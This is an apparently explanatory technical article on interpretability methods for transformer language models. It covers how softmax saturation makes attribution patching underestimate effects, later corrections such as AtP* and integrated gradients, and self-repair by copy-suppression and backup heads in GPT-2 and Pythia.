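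The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the direction of the patch. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 when the corrupted prompts used unrelated names and 0.92 when they swapped the two names, but with the swap, noising left all four induction heads outside the top 26. This makes sense if the swap changes every mention, because the repeated name's first occurrence then stays in the same position and the induction heads have no new information to pass on. Nanda's prompts changed only the repeated name, which moves that first occurrence, and two of the same induction heads stood out.

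Pairs of heads also interact. Noising head 8.6 alone lowers the logit difference by 1.21 and noising head 5.5 alone lowers it by 1.08, but noising both lowers it by about 1.79 instead of 2.30. The two heads are steps in the same route, so noising one reduces the effect of noising the other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head showed this overlap to some degree.

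Across the whole model, the separate effects are far from adding up to the total. Noising the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised.

All these patches replaced whole outputs, so they don't show how much of each interaction runs through attention patterns.

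### Saturated attention

The softmax is a common source of interaction. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. Attending only to the first would add 3 to the logit difference, and attending only to the second would subtract 3. The second token's score is 0, and the first token's score starts at 6:

| First token's score | Its attention weight | Head's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | 0.998 | 2.99 |
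| **5** | 0.993 | 2.96 |
| **−6** | 0.002 | −2.99 |

Lowering the score by 1 has almost no effect, but lowering it by 12 reverses the head's contribution. Similarly, according to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A weight of 1% reaches about one half when the score rises by 4.6.

Saturation affects exact patches as well as approximations. If the fall of 12 comes from four earlier heads that each lower the score by 3, patching one of them takes the score from 6 to 3 and lowers the contribution by 0.27. Four such effects add up to 1.08, but patching all four heads together lowers the contribution by 5.97. An experimenter who patched one head at a time would conclude that none of them has much effect on the later head's attention.

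### Why gradients miss it

Running a separate patch for every head at every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often begin with an estimate. Nanda introduced attribution patching, which treats the model as linear around the base run and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every activation. Nanda estimates that, for every head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes about 30,000 times less compute than running each patch.

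In the saturated example, the gradient of the weight with respect to the score is $0.9975 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0025$. If the score falls by 12, a linear estimate from this gradient is that the weight falls by 0.03 and the contribution by 0.18. The contribution actually falls by 5.97.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found that this was a frequent cause of missed queries and keys. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it. For a query patch, they combine the source run's query with the base run's keys to get a new pattern $\tilde A_{ij}$, and estimate the effect as

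$$\hat I = \sum_j \big(\tilde A_{ij} - A_{ij}\big)\, \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

In the example, the two weights change by −0.995 and 0.995, and the gradients with respect to them are 3 and −3, so the estimate is −5.97, which is correct. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, this correction removed most of the serious underestimates on the plotted pair of prompts.

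The correction covers only the head whose query or key the experimenter patches. If the patch replaces an earlier head's output, the gradient must still pass through the later head's saturated softmax. So an S-inhibition head could still look unimportant, even though the corrected estimate shows that the name mover's query matters.

Kramár and colleagues also address cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.8, its true effect is 0.2, but an estimate that overstates the indirect effect by a quarter gives zero. They therefore repeat the calculation, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the results.

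### Later estimates

*AtP\** has several successors. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) recomputes the head's output after a query, key or value patch, then approximates the later effects from there. Other methods take gradients at several points between the two runs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one of them, integrated gradients, as a remedy when the measure is flat at the starting point. In the saturated example, averaging the gradient at scores of 4.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −4.5 predicts that the weight falls by 0.96, close to the true 0.995. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the intermediate points adaptively to avoid flat regions, and reports improvements of up to 17.7% in how faithfully the selected circuits reproduce the model's behavior.

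Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the curvature of the measure at the starting point. They argue that local corrections like the one in *AtP\** are incomplete because most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. They found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. But that comparison uses the activation functions of MLP neurons, so it is weak evidence about how much error comes from the attention softmax.

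A single second-order step would not fix the estimate in the saturated example either. It predicts that the weight falls by only 0.21, because the curvature at a score of 6 is also small. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version, which divides the patch into smaller changes, suits such cases better. With five steps, it reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

A different problem arises when two tokens hold the same information. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Only removing both changes it. The gradient shows why:

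$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij} \sum_{k \neq j} A_{ik}\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to the weight on token $j$. If all the tokens that receive much attention are equally useful, the differences are zero and so is the sum. Edin and colleagues compute the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention over more tokens. This approximates removing several scores at once. It can therefore disagree with an exact patch of one score without being wrong, because the exact patch also shows no effect here.

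### Copy suppression and self-repair

When an experimenter removes one head, later heads change their outputs and partly make up for the loss. This compensation is called self-repair. The best-understood case involves head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score on the name task. *Copy Suppression* examined this head on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and reduces its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love".

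To find out how much of the head this description covers, the experimenters removed everything else from each of its two sides. On the OV side, they kept only the part of each token's output that lowers the logit of that same token. On the QK side, they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from replacing the head's entire direct effect with an average:

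| What the ablation simplifies | Effect of the head preserved |
|---|---|
| **QK side only** | 95.2% |
| **OV side only** | 81.1% |
| **Both** | 76.9% |

The separate losses of 4.8% and 18.9% add up to 23.7%, close to the joint loss of 23.1%, so the two simplifications hardly interact. These losses measure how well a simple rule describes each side of the head, not how much of the head's effect comes from its attention pattern. The QK version also keeps the actual attention weights on the tokens it selects.

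The same mechanism produces self-repair. Removing the name movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and subtracts less from the "Mary" logit. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together supplied 39% of the repair by later heads. Backup heads, by contrast, copy names. The name movers' output normally makes them attend less to the name in question, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed.

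Both kinds of repair depend on later heads attending differently, so freezing the patterns blocks them. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a suppressing head that responds to it subtracts 1. When the name mover is ablated and patterns are recomputed, the suppressing head subtracts only 0.2, so the ablation lowers the logit difference by 2.2. With frozen patterns, the suppressing head still subtracts 1, so the ablation lowers the logit difference by 3. The pattern share is again negative, at −36%.

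### A response already present before the damage

Whether backup heads switch on after damage or respond gradually all along is hard to tell from an ablation, which tests only one level of damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the level. They used pairs of name sentences with the two names exchanged and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 by steps from one sentence's values to the other's. With $\lambda = 1$ for the original outputs and $\lambda = -1$ for the exchanged ones, they modeled the contribution of each later head $r$ as

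$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head contributes more to the correct name as the name movers contribute less. Seven of the ten circuit heads in the last two layers followed such a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate levels. Other smooth curves might fit as well, but a response this gradual is evidence against a backup that activates only after the name movers fail.

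Ahmad and colleagues then compared the direction in which the name movers write with the weights that each later head uses to read. Across the ten heads, alignment with the query weights correlated with the size of the slope at 0.82, while alignment with the key and value weights correlated with it at about −0.25. This supports the idea that the repair goes through attention, though the sample is small and the study did not freeze any attention patterns to confirm it.

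Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar order with a different method. Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 responded most to the loss of the name movers, while 10.10 and 10.1 hardly responded. Head 10.7 changed from reducing support for the correct name by 1.25 to adding 0.27.

### Repair in larger models

Self-repair becomes less effective with size, at least on this task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the correct name from six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They account for the result as

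$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads and $H$ is the actual fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the repair from weaker copy suppression, $B$ is the repair from all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, which they studied separately, removing ten heads led to a repair of 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from other components. Freezing attention patterns would not block all of this, since normalization and MLPs can also compensate.

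When a contribution of 0.5 logits was removed, the smallest Pythia model compensated for the entire loss, while the largest still lost 0.38 logits. This is partly because copy suppression subtracts about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has less suppression that can be lifted to offset the loss.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also held the responding heads at their original outputs at the answer token. These results, in logits, are for removed contributions of about 0.8 to 0.9:

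| Model | Removed contribution | Damage with free responses | Backup heads held | Backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **410M** | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| **2.8B** | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| **12B** | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, almost all the damage appears only when the later heads can't respond. Preventing their response is close to an ablation with frozen patterns, but it also fixes the heads' values, so it gives an upper limit only for repair that shows up in those heads' own outputs. A further test on the same model removed the ablated heads' output only from the inputs of selected backup heads. The backup heads then stopped helping, so they seem to respond to changes that reach them through other components, which freezing just one connection would miss.

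### Combinations the model never produces

When attention patterns are frozen, a head may keep attending to "Mary" after the signal that made it do so is gone. The model never combines that pattern with those values in normal use. A critic can object that later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, so the result may reflect a malfunction. Nanda raises the same worry about ablation in general, since performance can fall either because the experimenter has isolated the right circuit or because the model is in an unfamiliar state.

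Evidence supports this concern for some interventions. Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing head 9.6's output with its average took it outside the range between its values on the two paired sentences in 40% of cases, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Further outside this range, most later heads stopped following their lines. Kramár and colleagues exclude zero and mean ablation from their definition of an effect because such values never occur. A frozen pattern is a milder case because the model did produce both the pattern and the values, though not together.

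In normal runs, an upstream change alters attention patterns and values together, so observing those runs can't show which of the two changed the answer. To isolate one route, the experimenter has to combine the pattern from one run with the values from another. Every path patch relies on the same kind of mismatch.

The reply is most convincing when the experimenter predicted the specific answer that the mixed state produces. In Wu and colleagues' graph task, for example, the mixed state produced the predicted answer in more than three quarters of cases, although that answer was correct for neither prompt. A malfunction would be unlikely to produce it so often. A malfunction is also less likely when patches in both directions agree and when patching random heads has weak effects.

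The objection is stronger when the only result is that the model gets worse, especially if the patch is large or fixes many heads at once. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, removing a contribution of 0.89 logits caused 1.77 logits of damage when the responding heads were held fixed. The extra damage must come from the held heads and their effects on later layers, so it would be a mistake to attribute all the damage to the removed heads. The objection also holds for claims that go beyond the route, such as predictions of what the model would do without a head.
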